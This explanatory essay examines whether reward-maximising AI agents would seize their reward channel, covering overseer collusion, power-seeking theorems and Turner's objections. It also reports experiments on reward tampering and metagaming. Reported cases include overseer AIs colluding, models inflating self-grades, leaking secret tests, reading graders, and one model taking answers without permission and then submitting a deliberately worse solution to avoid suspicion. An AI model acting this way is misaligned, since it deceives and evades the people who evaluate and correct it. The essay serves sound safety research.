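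Cohen would presumably answer that the promise would take little effort to keep, since the same defences could protect everyone's reward. AI systems might also be better than people at making promises that others can check, perhaps by inspecting each other's programs. But an overseer inspecting a program written by a much more capable system would have much the same difficulty as the people who asked it to keep watch.

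The number of overseers may also matter. If each of ten overseers has an independent 10 per cent chance of reporting the offer, there is about a 35 per cent chance that nobody does. If all ten are copies of one system and always decide alike, that chance is 90 per cent. Bengio and colleagues consider collusion especially likely among copies of one AI because they share the same goals. Developers could also give a reward of 1.0 per step for a report, matching the most the plotter can promise, but this would reward false alarms unless they could check each report. One proposed remedy is to build an overseer with no long-term stake in reward, which would have no use for the offer.

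Cohen expected two equally advanced agents to cooperate too, and to exclude people. A system for deflecting comets, for instance, would protect both agents' rewards. In *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, Stavrianos reports the opposing intuition that most sufficiently advanced agents would fight over resources. Which is more likely depends partly on whether the agents need things they can share, such as a comet defence, or things only one of them can use, such as a given unit of electricity.

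A fight between AIs wouldn't necessarily protect people, and even an AI on the human side might not stop a hostile one in time. Bengio and colleagues give the example of an engineered virus. A friendly AI might design a vaccine quickly, but clinical trials and manufacturing could still take months.

A host suggested giving one agent the explicit goal of thwarting the other. Cohen compared this to two people shooting basketballs at the same hoop from opposite sides, hoping the balls will collide above it every time. If either player slips, the other scores. If a defence has a 99.9 per cent chance of holding each day, independently of other days, it has a 69 per cent chance of lasting a year and less than a 3 per cent chance of lasting ten years.

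In that arithmetic, a single lapse is fatal, but it need not be if people can step in and restore the balance. However, Cohen thought the two agents might act on the world mainly by showing text to people, who could upset the balance themselves. If one agent convinced people that the other meant them harm, they would stop listening to the other agent, even when its warnings were true.

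## Why an agent that controls its reward would still want more resources

A dog that gets into the treat cupboard eats until it is full and then sleeps. An agent that had taken control of its camera might likewise stop seeking more. Its reward would already be at its maximum, so it seems to have no reason to use up the energy that people need to live.

The dog stops when it is full because another treat is worth nothing to it. Capping the agent's reward at 1 per step doesn't make the agent stop, because it can still lose control of its reward. It chooses actions by expected future reward, so it gains from anything that makes that loss less likely.

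### One chance in a million

A host of Hear This Idea suggested that an agent could just seal itself off with its pieces of paper and keep people out. Cohen replied, "But what if a comet comes?" He said an agent would pick actions that raised its probability of getting the maximum reward for the next million years from $1 - 10^{-6}$ to $1 - 10^{-7}$.

Suppose the maximum is one unit of reward a year, and a failure costs the agent all million units. The improvement then adds

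$$(10^{-6} - 10^{-7}) \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 0.9$$

expected units. (If failures come at random times, the average failure costs only half the total and the gain is 0.45.) Cutting the risk by another factor of ten adds 0.09, and the next cut after that adds 0.009. The gains never reach zero, so an agent that only maximises expected reward never has enough protection.

The gains are also tiny, because once the risk is down to $10^{-7}$, all further improvements together can add at most 0.1 units to a total of a million. Cohen's argument requires an agent that pursues even these gains because nothing counts against doing so. He said people have an intuitive sense that using energy is bad, but it was unclear to him how anyone would build that into an agent.

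Real agents may not be able to tell such plans apart. An agent whose learned estimates of future reward are wrong by 1 per cent can't use them to rank two plans whose rewards differ by one part in a million. It could instead notice that a plan removes one danger and adds none, without estimating any totals, but few plans on the scale of a comet defence have no drawbacks.

### Discounts, costs and "good enough"

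Discounting makes the gain smaller but doesn't eliminate it. With a discount factor of 0.9 per year, one unit a year forever is worth 10, and the improvement from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-7}$ adds 0.000009 instead of 0.9. The agent also keeps receiving reward while it builds, because the camera still reads 1, whereas it lost 100 steps of reward in the attempt to seize control. A sharp cut-off works better than a discount, since an agent that counts only the next ten years gains nothing by deflecting a comet due in a hundred. Averaging reward over time instead of adding it up makes no difference, as Cohen told the hosts.

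Penalizing the agent for using resources can stop it from seeking more. Suppose each tenfold cut in risk uses energy that reduces the agent's reward by 0.5 units. The agent makes a cut worth 0.9 units but declines the next one, which is worth 0.09. However, a meter has to measure the energy, and that meter becomes part of the reward process. An agent that has learned to put paper in front of a camera may tamper with the meter too.

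A designer could instead have the agent accept any plan that is good enough, such as one with a 99.9999 per cent chance of keeping its reward for a million years. The agent could then stop looking for a better plan, but the rule wouldn't require it to. A plan to cover the Earth in defences would also be good enough, as would a plan to build a second agent that maximises without limit and guards the camera. Designers would still have to make the rule favour more modest plans.

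A cap on the total reward over the agent's lifetime comes closer to a full stomach. If the agent can collect at most 1,000 units, it has nothing left to gain once it has them. Until then it still gains from protecting its supply, but cutting the chance of losing that supply from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-7}$ is now worth at most 0.0009 units.

Any such limit has to cover everything the agent cares about. *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, an online supplement to the AI-risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that people want only so much oxygen but would probably take much more wealth if they could easily get it. An agent with even one unlimited desire would likewise always want more. But this leaves open how hard it would work to get more, since the unlimited desire could be as weak as its desire for the last 0.1 units.

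Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes giving an AI the things it wants when they are easy to provide. The main case is an AI that mostly wants to help and can't yet plausibly overpower its developers, but whose drive to score well makes its safety work sloppy. If it got the score anyway, it might concentrate on the work. Like feeding a dog before leaving it alone in the kitchen, this is sensible as long as the appetite has a limit. The proposal is compatible with Cohen's argument, which concerns agents that are already strong enough to secure their own reward.

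### Editing its own memory

An agent that can deflect comets can presumably also change its own code. Cohen said that if the agent thinks reward is the number the camera sees, changing its code won't raise that number. If it thinks reward is the value in a certain memory cell, it still has to protect that cell after setting it to the maximum, so it needs the same defenses around a smaller object.

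One of the hosts asked whether the agent could erase its memory of the times it had missed out on reward. Cohen couldn't think of any theory consistent with the agent's experience that predicted this would bring it more reward. A person may feel better after forgetting a bad year, but the agent is adding up future rewards, and forgetting past losses wouldn't increase the total.

Similar reasoning suggests that the agent wouldn't rewrite itself to be content with what it has. When deciding whether to make the change, it would still value the extra 0.9 units, so it would count the change as a loss. Cohen made a related point about beliefs. An agent that deleted a hypothesis it had no evidence against might be deleting the correct one, and could then miss out on all the reward.

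These replies assume an agent that plans. An agent that acts from habit might set its memory cell to the maximum by accident, and every action would then bring the same reward. It would soon come to expect that reward, so its reward prediction errors would fall to zero and it would stop learning. Like the dog asleep in the cupboard, it would not build a fortress to avoid being switched off, because it has never lost the reward and can't foresee losing it.

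### From a fortress to people's food

In the article that The Decoder reprinted, Cohen and Hutter list asteroids, cosmic rays and meddling humans as things that might damage the camera. The agent can always use more energy to guard against them, which in their view puts it in competition with people "for every joule of usable energy on Earth". People need some of that energy to grow food. According to the University of Oxford's account of the research, the agent might also harm people more directly, by eliminating anyone who could take the photograph off its lens.

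It matters which of these reasons is stronger, because protection has diminishing returns. Suppose the risk to the agent's million units of reward starts at one in a million, and every 1 per cent of the Earth's usable energy that the agent uses for protection halves the remaining risk.

| Share of energy already used | Remaining risk | Expected gain from the next 1 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $10^{-6}$ | 0.5 |
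| 10% | $9.8 \times 10^{-10}$ | 0.0005 |
| 50% | $8.9 \times 10^{-22}$ | $4.4 \times 10^{-16}$ |
| 99% | $1.6 \times 10^{-36}$ | $7.9 \times 10^{-31}$ |

A pure maximiser still takes the last 1 per cent, even if people are living on it. But almost any other consideration would outweigh a gain that small. If people had a one-in-a-billion chance of disrupting the camera during the million years, getting rid of them would be worth 0.001 units, vastly more than the energy they use is worth. Even if the risk fell much more slowly with energy use, halving only each time the agent doubled the energy it used, the last 1 per cent would be worth about 0.0001 units.

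So the agent's main reason to harm people would be that they might interfere, and competition for energy would be a much weaker reason. But if people made the reward slightly safer, perhaps by repairing machinery after a fault the agent had not foreseen, the agent would have good reason to leave them their food. Cohen and Hutter's conclusion about every joule holds only if people are useless or dangerous to the agent. That is plausible for an agent that can do everything people can do, but it is an extra assumption.

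Expansion also creates risks. Larger defences have more parts that can fail, and may need helpers, which could turn out to pursue other goals. Explaining why the agent wouldn't take its own computer apart, Cohen told Hear This Idea that doing things that have never been done before becomes less attractive once the agent is extremely sure of its reward, with a chance of failure around $10^{-10}$. The same caution should apply to covering a continent with power stations. A project that cuts the risk of losing the reward from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-7}$ is worthwhile only if its own chance of causing that loss is below about $9 \times 10^{-7}$, and this limit shrinks tenfold with each further tenfold cut.

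So the agent might eventually do best to stop building. It could delay this by working slowly and testing each stage far from the camera. But the argument doesn't show that it would stop before people lose their farmland, and an agent worried about interference would deal with people early.

People could try to bargain, offering to leave the camera alone in return for enough energy to live on. The agent would hardly miss the energy, so its decision depends on which option is safer. Suppose a fight carries a one-in-10,000 chance that the agent loses everything, for an expected loss of 100 units, and people would break the deal with a probability of one in 100,000, for an expected loss of 10. The agent takes the deal. If its chance of losing a fight later falls to one in a million, the expected loss from fighting is only 1 unit, and it breaks the deal, as Bengio and colleagues would expect.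 A lasting deal would therefore require people to remain a serious threat in a fight and still be trusted to keep their side of the deal.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

An agent can seek power without tampering with anything. Cohen accepted that even an agent convinced that its reward depends on the number on the magic box might seek power to make sure the world stayed good. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad summarises the general idea that power is useful for most goals, so a wide variety of agents will pursue it, and then examines what the theorems imply for existential risk.

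The best-known of these theorems come from Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They consider a world with a finite number of states, where each action leads to other states with fixed probabilities. A reward function assigns a number to every state, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as that function allows. They define the power of a state $s$ as

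$$\text{POWER}(s, \gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_R\bigl[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\bigr].$$

$V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the largest total discounted reward the agent can collect from $s$ under the reward function $R$. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent is already in $s$ and can't affect that reward. The expectation averages over many possible reward functions, and the fraction in front puts the result on a per-step scale. If each state's reward is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, a state the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, and a state where it can either stay or move permanently to one other state has a power of 2/3.

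Suppose an agent must end up in the kitchen, in the garden or switched off. There are six ways to assign three different rewards, one to each outcome, and being switched off gets the highest reward in two of them. In the other four, an agent that maximises its average reward over unlimited time avoids being switched off. With 99 possible outcomes besides being switched off, it avoids being switched off in 99 per cent of the assignments.

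Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this result, using symmetries in the layout of the world to count reward assignments. A switched-off agent can't go anywhere else, so policies that maximise average reward tend to avoid shutdown. Likewise, most reward functions in Pac-Man make it better not to die immediately, even though most of them look nothing like the game's score. They also prove that keeping more options open tends to be optimal for any discount factor, but only under stricter symmetry conditions.

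The agent in these theorems sees the whole state of the world and acts optimally. In a later version of the paper, which Longterm Wiki's *Turner et al. formal results* reproduces, Turner and colleagues add a footnote assuming that reward functions reasonably describe a trained agent's goals, and concede that this is sometimes untrue. "Most" in the theorems means most ways of shuffling the rewards among the states, but engineers don't shuffle rewards at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, and they say their results don't prove that superintelligent AI will seek power.

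A more powerful state is also not always the better choice. In one of the paper's examples, going north leads to a state with a power of 3/4, and going north-east leads to a state with a power of 2/3. The northern state has a higher average value, but going north is the best choice for only a third of reward functions because it is a detour for most of them.

The theorems don't explain the fortress well. The claim that an optimal agent would gather resources at other agents' expense is only a conjecture in the paper. In the three-place example, an agent that reaches its favourite place is certain to stay there, so it has nothing to protect and no use for more energy. It behaves like the dog that falls asleep in the cupboard. Cohen's agent keeps building because some danger always remains, which follows from his assumptions about the world, not from counting reward functions.

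*Optimal Policies* also leaves open whether real agents, which are never optimal, would behave this way. A follow-up, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, doesn't require optimality. It requires only that the agent be retargetable, which roughly means that changing its settings can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. Many ways of making decisions are retargetable, and this is enough to produce a tendency to seek power. The result is still about most settings of an agent, so it can't show what one particular trained agent will do.

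### An objective fixed in advance

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much a designer has to tell a very capable agent to make it safe. In their model, people's true preferences give every outcome a score between −1 and 1. The agent has a proxy reward function that only approximates those scores, and it picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. Both the true scores and the proxy rewards are consequentialist, meaning they depend only on the outcome and not on how the agent brought it about.

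One example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. The proxy counts outages and checks whether the code passes simulated tests. Most outages happen because sensors trigger a protective shutdown, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds. It then alters the simulator to keep passing the tests, which leaves the grid open to a catastrophic blackout. The designers could patch either fault once they knew about it, but there are too many possible faults to list in advance.

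Here, "catastrophe" means an expected score below a safety threshold $V^\dagger$, whether or not anyone dies. The threshold is set somewhere between two benchmarks. The first, $V_0$, is the best expected score from a policy chosen with no knowledge of the world or of people's preferences. For instance, a robot running an untrained neural network falls over and does no further harm. The second, $\overline V$, is the best expected score when a very capable agent optimises an objective that reflects nothing about what people want.

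Their main theorem says that avoiding catastrophe requires

$$I(r^*; \hat r) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p}\; d\bigl(V^\dagger \,\|\, \overline V + \overline\sigma/2\bigr).$$

The left side is the number of bits of information that the proxy $\hat r$ contains about the true preferences $r^*$. On the right, $p$ is the highest probability with which the agent could bring about any one specific outcome, averaged over the worlds it might be in. The quantity $d$ measures, in bits, how much a coin that lands heads with probability $V^\dagger$ differs from one that lands heads with probability $\overline V + \overline\sigma/2$, where $\overline\sigma$ is the spread of true scores around $\overline V$.

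With a threshold of 0.5 and 0.001 for the second coin, $d$ is about 4 bits. If every outcome's attainability is at most one in a million, the designer has to convey at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is manageable. Marklund and colleagues consider much larger numbers. For the coding agent, an outcome is a complete record of everything it will ever observe, which might take terabytes to specify, and the designer might need to specify millions or billions of acceptable outcomes in case the first ones prove unattainable. The bound gets that large only if acceptable outcomes are extraordinarily rare among all possible outcomes.

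The theorem also makes the unrealistic assumption that the true scores of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is good reveals nothing about an almost identical one. A second theorem lets the agent generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but not between groups. Marklund and colleagues argue that this is unlikely to help much, because similar outcomes tend to be about equally hard to reach. But if some broad group, such as "the grid runs roughly as it does today", is attainable in almost every world, $p$ is close to 1 and the bound falls back to a few bits. How much information a safe objective needs therefore depends largely on how coarse people's preferences are, which the theorem takes as given.

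As with the bear, the danger in the model comes from the agent's competence. The agent knows the true environment and maximises its proxy perfectly, and the designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about the world. Marklund and colleagues note that developers usually stop training early and deploy systems that no longer learn and aren't explicitly optimising an objective of this kind. They prove in their third theorem that, under a mild condition, an agent held close enough to its default behaviour can do better than $V_0$ even if its proxy contains very little information.

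An agent that maximises the number its camera sees is an extreme case in this model. Its objective is the same whatever people want, so the objective contains no information about their preferences, and the agent's expected score can't be higher than $\overline V$. The definitions alone imply that the agent falls below the safety threshold whenever there is any spread in those scores. But how bad that is for people depends on how far $\overline V$ lies below $V_0$. Marklund and colleagues assume a large gap, and support this assumption with the example of a superintelligent robot that rearranges the world to maximise a random function of its camera images.

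## Whether training with reward produces an agent that wants reward

Cohen's agent covers the camera because it chooses actions by how much reward it expects from them. A programmer can write a planner that works this way, but most of today's AI systems get their behaviour from training that never requires them to predict reward. If such training gives an agent habits, or makes it care about the task itself, the agent may have no reason to seek control of its reward, the equivalent of the dog's treat cupboard.

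Alex Turner, who led the work on the power-seeking theorems, objected in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) to the assumption that an agent trained with reward ends up wanting it. Later that year, *Models Don't "Get Reward"* used the same objection directly against the comparison with a dog. It is the strongest objection to the comparison because it accepts that reward shapes behaviour and disputes only what the agent ends up wanting.

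### What one update does

Turner was mainly discussing policy-gradient methods. These let a program act, score its actions, and then change its internal numbers, called weights, to make high-scoring actions more likely.

Take a program with a single weight, $w$, that can either sit or wander off when it hears "sit". It sits with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w}}.$$

With $w = 0$, the program sits half the time. Each time it acts, a separate training program records the action, works out the reward $r$ (1 for sitting, 0 for wandering off) and changes the weight:

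$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,(r - b)\,\frac{\partial \log \pi(a)}{\partial w}.$$

Here $\pi(a)$ is the probability the policy assigned to the action it took, and the derivative gives the direction to move the weight to make that action more likely. The baseline $b$ is the average of recent rewards, so $r - b$ is positive when the action did better than usual. As before, $\alpha$ is the learning rate.

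Suppose $\alpha = 1$ and $b = 0.5$. If the program sits, $r - b$ is 0.5 and the derivative is $1 - p = 0.5$. If it wanders off, $r - b$ is −0.5 and the derivative is $-p = -0.5$. The product is 0.25 in both cases, so the weight rises by 0.25 and the program now sits 56 per cent of the time. A large language model has billions of weights, and its action may be a page of text, but the same rule changes every weight.

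The reward appears only in the training program's calculation. The policy takes in the word "sit" and outputs an action, but it does not receive the action's score of 1. If the engineers stopped computing rewards, the policy would stop learning but would sit as often as before. Engineers can also build the kind of agent Cohen defines, which receives its rewards along with its observations.

### Breeding dogs that sit

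In the usual explanation, a dog likes biscuits and learns that sitting gets it more. *Models Don't "Get Reward"* instead compares training to selective breeding. Someone asks a hundred dogs to sit, breeds from the ones that do and kills the rest. After enough generations, the dogs sit on command without ever having had a biscuit.

The post also includes a thought experiment in which a model in training is conscious. The model wakes up with no memories, acts for a while, loses consciousness and wakes up again, each time with slightly different inclinations and no idea why.

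This doesn't make training with reward safe, and the post doesn't claim that it does; it only rejects the idea that a model wants reward from the outset. People may approve of an answer they would have rejected if they had known more, and training then makes such answers more likely, whether or not the model wants approval. Training could also happen to produce a model that pursues some goal closely tied to approval and deceives people to achieve it.

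It goes too far, though, in treating it as obvious that a model can't learn the goal "get more reward" because it never sees the reward. People want many things they never see, such as a good reputation after death. A language model has read a lot about reinforcement learning before anyone trains it with rewards, so it can have the idea of a grader without ever seeing a grade.

Breeding is also a poor analogy for policy-gradient training. A breeder doesn't need to know how the brains of dogs that sit differ from those of other dogs, and waits for useful variations to appear. The policy-gradient rule calculates, for every weight, which small change would have made a rewarded action more likely, and makes all those changes at once. A closer analogy would be a surgeon who watches one dog's brain while it sits, adjusts the brain to make sitting more likely, and removes the dog's memory of the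 session.

Some readers of the post defended the comparison between reward and a dog biscuit. They argued that when a dog eats a biscuit, chemicals released in its brain change the connections that had just made it sit, and the dog doesn't have to remember the biscuit to learn from it. The blocking experiment in which light activated rats' dopamine neurons supports them, because the dopamine signal caused learning regardless of what the rats thought about food.

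A biscuit can therefore serve as $r$ in the update rule. But a dog also tastes the biscuit, remembers it and can plan to get another, which is why it goes to the cupboard. The program has no equivalent of the taste unless its inputs supply one or its training happens to produce one.

### Pizza, litter and a button

Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. He uses the example of eating pizza with friends to show how people avoid becoming one. The taste triggers reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the pizza, such as the thought that the shop is nearby or that it will be fun to see everyone. Thoughts about reward get stronger only if the person was having them. Someone who goes to the shop thinking about how rewarding the pizza will be does become a bit more of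 a reward optimizer, and Turner accepts that an agent can become one this way.

He then imagines a person who trains a robot to put away rubbish by pressing a button each time it succeeds. The robot is processing information about rubbish when the person presses the button, so training strengthens whatever in the robot recognises rubbish and moves towards it. Later the robot becomes clever enough to understand the button and to predict that pressing it would make the robot more inclined to press it again. But a robot that cares about putting away rubbish gains nothing from that. Like the monk who turned down narcotics, it even has a reason to avoid the button, since a robot addicted to pressing it would leave the rubbish where it was.

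Turner argues that selecting agents for getting a lot of reward need not produce agents that seek reward. His example is evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes, though most people don't make that their aim. Selecting for reward also selects for whatever always comes with it. If an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training favors reaching red things as much as reaching the goal.

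Turner asks why an untrained robot would think about reward any more than about the colour of the walls. In a blue room, blue walls accompany putting rubbish away as reliably as reward does. But wall colour changes from room to room, while reward accompanies success in every room. Turner allows that training on a broad range of tasks may strengthen reward-focused thinking more than any skill that is useful in only one task. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* likewise suggests that training might favour a single goal that applies in every context.

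Suppose a developer trains a model on 200 kinds of task, 1,000 times each. Training can strengthen a skill useful for only one kind of task at most 1,000 times, but it can strengthen a habit of working out what will score well in all 200,000 attempts. A habit of following the instructions would also be useful in all 200,000, as long as the scoring matches the instructions. The two habits lead to different scores only where the scoring is faulty. If it is faulty in 1 per cent of attempts, working out what will score well leads to a higher score than following the instructions in 2,000 attempts, and a lower score in none. So the quality of the scoring may matter more than the amount of training.

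### Agents that plan for reward

In 2023, Turner added a note limiting his essay to policy-gradient methods that do not use a learned model of the world. The restriction matters here because Cohen's warning is about agents that plan with such a model.

Some methods are guaranteed to make reward the target. Value iteration, for example, keeps a table that estimates future reward for every situation. A large reward raises the estimates for neighbouring situations, then for their neighbours, until the whole table leads towards it. According to Turner, such an algorithm would eventually send a person across the world to take a sufficiently rewarding drug. He argues that the guarantee fails for real agents because it depends on trying every action, and an agent that did so would soon destroy itself.

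A planner, though, can predict the result of an action without trying it. A dog that has watched its trainer take treats from the cupboard can predict that opening the door will lead to treats. If a programmer has written the agent to search for the plan with the highest predicted reward, then predicted reward is its target by design. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer gwern argued, against Turner, that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. It also asks for proofs or experiments that would settle how broad that range is.

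Turner agrees about the extreme case. He writes that AIXI, the ideal learner whose variants Ring and Orseau studied, "will always kill you and then wirehead forever" unless its reward is something like a constant. He considers this irrelevant to practice because he doesn't expect trained systems to resemble AIXI, even in the limit. He and Cohen therefore disagree mostly about what trained networks become. That question is harder to answer for language models, because policy-gradient training acts on a system that can already reason in words about the consequences of its actions.

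### An observation that stands for success

When the hosts of Hear This Idea asked Cohen about both posts, he suggested dropping the word "reward". The video-game player in his example keeps meeting unfamiliar games, so it has to treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence of what it should be doing. That evidence serves as the reward in his argument, and it reaches the agent through some physical process that the agent can interfere with.

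This is a good answer to the claim that the model never sees its reward. To handle tasks it hasn't practised, a policy that never receives $r$ must still receive some information about which task it faces. One of the hosts added that nobody needs to build in an interest in the score. If training keeps the versions of a Mario-playing program that do best, those versions will tend to be the ones that attend to the score at the edge of the screen. Cohen agreed that a successful network would have to do something like testing hypotheses.

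Using an observation as evidence of a goal is different from having the observation as the goal. Suppose a person types an instruction to book a flight. An assistant that aims to fulfill whatever text is on its screen could replace the text with "do nothing" and succeed at once. An assistant that uses the text to find out what the person wants would gain nothing by doing this, because the person would still need a flight. The two assistants behave identically until one of them can edit the text. Cohen's argument shows that a capable agent will depend on some channel like this text, and his argument about competing models is meant to show that the agent would test whether the channel is all that matters. Turner would reply that even if the test succeeded, the second assistant would have no reason to act on the result.

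Cohen thought the disagreement was partly about wording. He would describe a chess program as convinced that reward comes from winning, while others would say it just wants to win. He preferred his wording because it draws attention to how strong a bias the program needs to stay convinced.

He also doubted that anything could get far more reward than any person could unless it was trying to. This can't be true of every skill, since a pocket calculator is better than everyone at arithmetic without trying to be. His claim is more persuasive for an agent that has to succeed at thousands of tasks and must first work out how each one is scored.

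### The example of evolution

One of the hosts brought up evolution too and asked whether people were a counterexample. Cohen replied that evolution is a slow and rather stupid optimiser that hasn't finished optimising us. He expected future learning algorithms to discard policies that get less reward much faster than evolution discards genes.

He had a better argument about imagined experience. Evolution can select only on what happens to real animals. Sperm banks are recent, so evolution has had little time to produce people who are keen to use them. An engineer whose training program includes a learned model of the world can train the policy on situations that have never occurred. If wanting sex is normally a good substitute for wanting descendants, training in an imagined world with contraception would include cases where the substitute fails, and could correct the policy before it encountered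 real contraception.

Imagined practice would also weaken the protection that habit offers. A policy that has practised raiding the cupboard thousands of times in a learned model has earlier successes to build on, even if nobody has ever left the real cupboard unlocked. But whether those imagined raids are rewarded depends on whether the model predicts reward from the treat or from the trainer's satisfaction. Turner's example of people also remains partly convincing, since it shows that a long process of selection can produce highly capable agents that pursue something other than what they were selected for.

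### Reward as evidence about value

Philosophers have a version of this dispute about people. *Evidentialism about Reward* (de Font-Reaulx, 2026) describes two requirements for whatever serves as reward in a mind. It has to be simple enough to come from innate signals, such as the taste of sugar, because those signals update our expectations. It also has to be what we are ultimately trying to get.

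If the innate signals meet both demands, science and love are just roundabout ways to stimulate ourselves, and the best life would be spent pressing a button. If reward is instead the satisfaction of goals we have acquired, such as raising happy children, it is hard to explain how we acquired them, because learning a goal seems to require already having something to aim at.

De Font-Reaulx separates the two roles. He treats the reward signal as evidence about a hidden quantity, "basic value", which the mind tries to get. He compares this to sight, where we use light on the retina to judge how far away a tree is, but the distance is a fact about the tree. On this view, a reward signal we have manufactured is like an optical illusion, and we can disregard it once we know where it came from. He doesn't claim that basic value has to exist. We can understand the psychology of a man who tries to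 maximise holiness even if there is no such thing as holiness.

In his formal version, a hidden parameter $\theta$ determines how much basic value each outcome has, and the agent updates its beliefs about $\theta$ by Bayes' rule. Ordinary temporal-difference learning can also reach the right answer, under standard technical assumptions, if the signal at each step is correct on average about basic value. It fails if the signal is systematically wrong, as when someone who values health learns what to eat from the taste of sugar.

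De Font-Reaulx concludes that a rational agent of this kind would not tamper with its reward, because it would be giving itself misleading evidence about its own target. That holds if the agent is sure that the reward signal isn't the target. The agent in the earlier example earns 0.7 per step by obeying and could get 1.0 by covering the camera. If it gives a 10 per cent probability to the hypothesis that basic value is the number it receives, abandoning its work to cover the camera has an expected value of only 0.1, assuming that the neglected work is worth nothing, so it obeys. But if it can do its work and cover the camera at the same time, it expects $0.9 \times 0.7 + 0.1 \times 1.0 = 0.73$, which is slightly better than obeying. It must weigh that gain against everything it could have learned from an uncovered camera.

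Unlike Cohen's agent, this one can't settle the matter by writing a high number on a sheet of paper, because that would show only that it can produce high numbers, which it already knew. The proposal thus describes a coherent kind of agent that uses reward without wanting it. But it is an account of natural minds, and it gives little reason to expect that a policy-gradient update will turn a language model into such an agent.

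### Models that mark their own work

Experiments with current systems have to separate three things that can look alike: specification gaming, reward tampering, and a lasting aim of getting reward.

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), an early experiment on reward tampering in language models, Carson Denison and colleagues led one of Anthropic's models by stages towards a task in which it could rewrite its own reward function. It did so in well under 1 per cent of about 33,000 trials. The study showed that tampering can happen, but the low rate fits Turner's view that training doesn't normally produce an agent devoted to reward.

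Tampering is much more common when the reward is easier to reach. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) trained two fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, with a policy-gradient method like the one above. The tasks were single-digit arithmetic, judging whether a film review was positive, and summarising a news article in one sentence. Each run had 500 rounds.

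The experiment had three conditions. In the control runs, an external measure of accuracy set the reward. In the "honest" runs, the model also graded itself, but the grade had no effect. In the "self-grade" runs, the model's own grade was its reward. The honest and self-grade runs used the same prompts, so any difference between them comes from the link between grade and reward.

On summaries, the self-grading Llama model's reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy was about 0.05. In the control runs, both were about 0.20. The gap between grade and accuracy reached about 0.92 when the grade was the reward, but it was already about 0.55 when the grade didn't affect the reward, so much of it was ordinary overconfidence. On film reviews, the gap was only about 0.20. Africa and Ting suggest that ambiguous tasks make grade inflation more attractive. The difference may also be partly due to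 accuracy, because the gap can't be larger than 1 minus the accuracy, which leaves a model that is usually right little room to exaggerate. In arithmetic, Mistral kept an accuracy of about 0.75 while still inflating its grades, so a model can learn to do a task and to cheat on its grading at the same time.

An inflated grade feeds false information to the reward process, so it has the same effect as input tampering. But the experimenters built this route to reward, much as Olds and Milner wired up the bar for their rats. The update rule is enough to explain the result, because any high grade the model happened to write brought a high reward, which made high grades more likely. Nothing in the experiment shows that either model had a lasting aim of getting reward, or would have looked for another way to get it if the grade had stopped counting.

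### Cheating in evaluations

In June 2025, METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published *Recent frontier models are reward hacking*. A year later, on one of its standard set-ups, it detected cheating at a higher rate in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes one way the model cheated, which was to hide code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about a task's secret tests.

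A model that learns the tests in advance can pass them without solving the problem. This is specification gaming, because the model leaves the tests and the scoring unchanged. The model might do this because it wants reward, or because it has a habit of passing tests by any available means.

Højmark and colleagues report that intermediate versions of OpenAI's model o3 often searched for the grader, the program that marked their work, and read it. In the team's own tests of reward-seeking, the models did so in up to a third of attempts. Cohen would predict this interest in the grader from an agent that wonders where its reward comes from. But reading a grader is not the same as changing it, and a model may read it to get through one task without having any goal that lasts beyond that task.

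Højmark and colleagues cite a stranger example from Anthropic's own documentation, involving the company's model Claude Mythos. The model got access without permission to the correct answers for a task, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The disguise is more worrying than the gaming involved in taking the answers, because it depends on anticipating how people might view the result.

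### Reasoning about the grader

Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied this sort of reasoning in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a post published by OpenAI. They use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight that is outside the task's story, such as reasoning about how a hidden grader probably works. Metagaming increased during part of the reinforcement learning for OpenAI's o3, in tests of ability and alignment and in games.

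The increase in reasoning about reward came before any safety training, according to a passage quoted in a discussion of *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*. Schoen and Nitishinskaya had also seen more of this reasoning when models received further capabilities training after safety training, though they hadn't looked into it closely.

A model can think about its grader without cheating it, just as a student who wonders what the examiner is looking for usually does a better exam. The critical essay *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* notes that successful reward hacking stayed very rare over the same stretch of training, and the post describes metagaming as harmless in itself. The essay also questions whether the published transcripts show what the post claims.

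What a model writes while reasoning is weak evidence of its motives. It may take the grader into account without mentioning it, or mention it and then do something unrelated, so some researchers have looked inside the network. Højmark and colleagues report Anthropic's finding that in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of awareness of a grader even though the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal representation of the grader in another model, Claude Fable 5, during training tasks, the model's behaviour changed and its reward fell. This is good evidence that the representation helped produce high scores, so a policy can represent the grader without ever receiving a grade. It doesn't show that the model wanted the scores for their own sake.

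### Opposite beliefs about the grader

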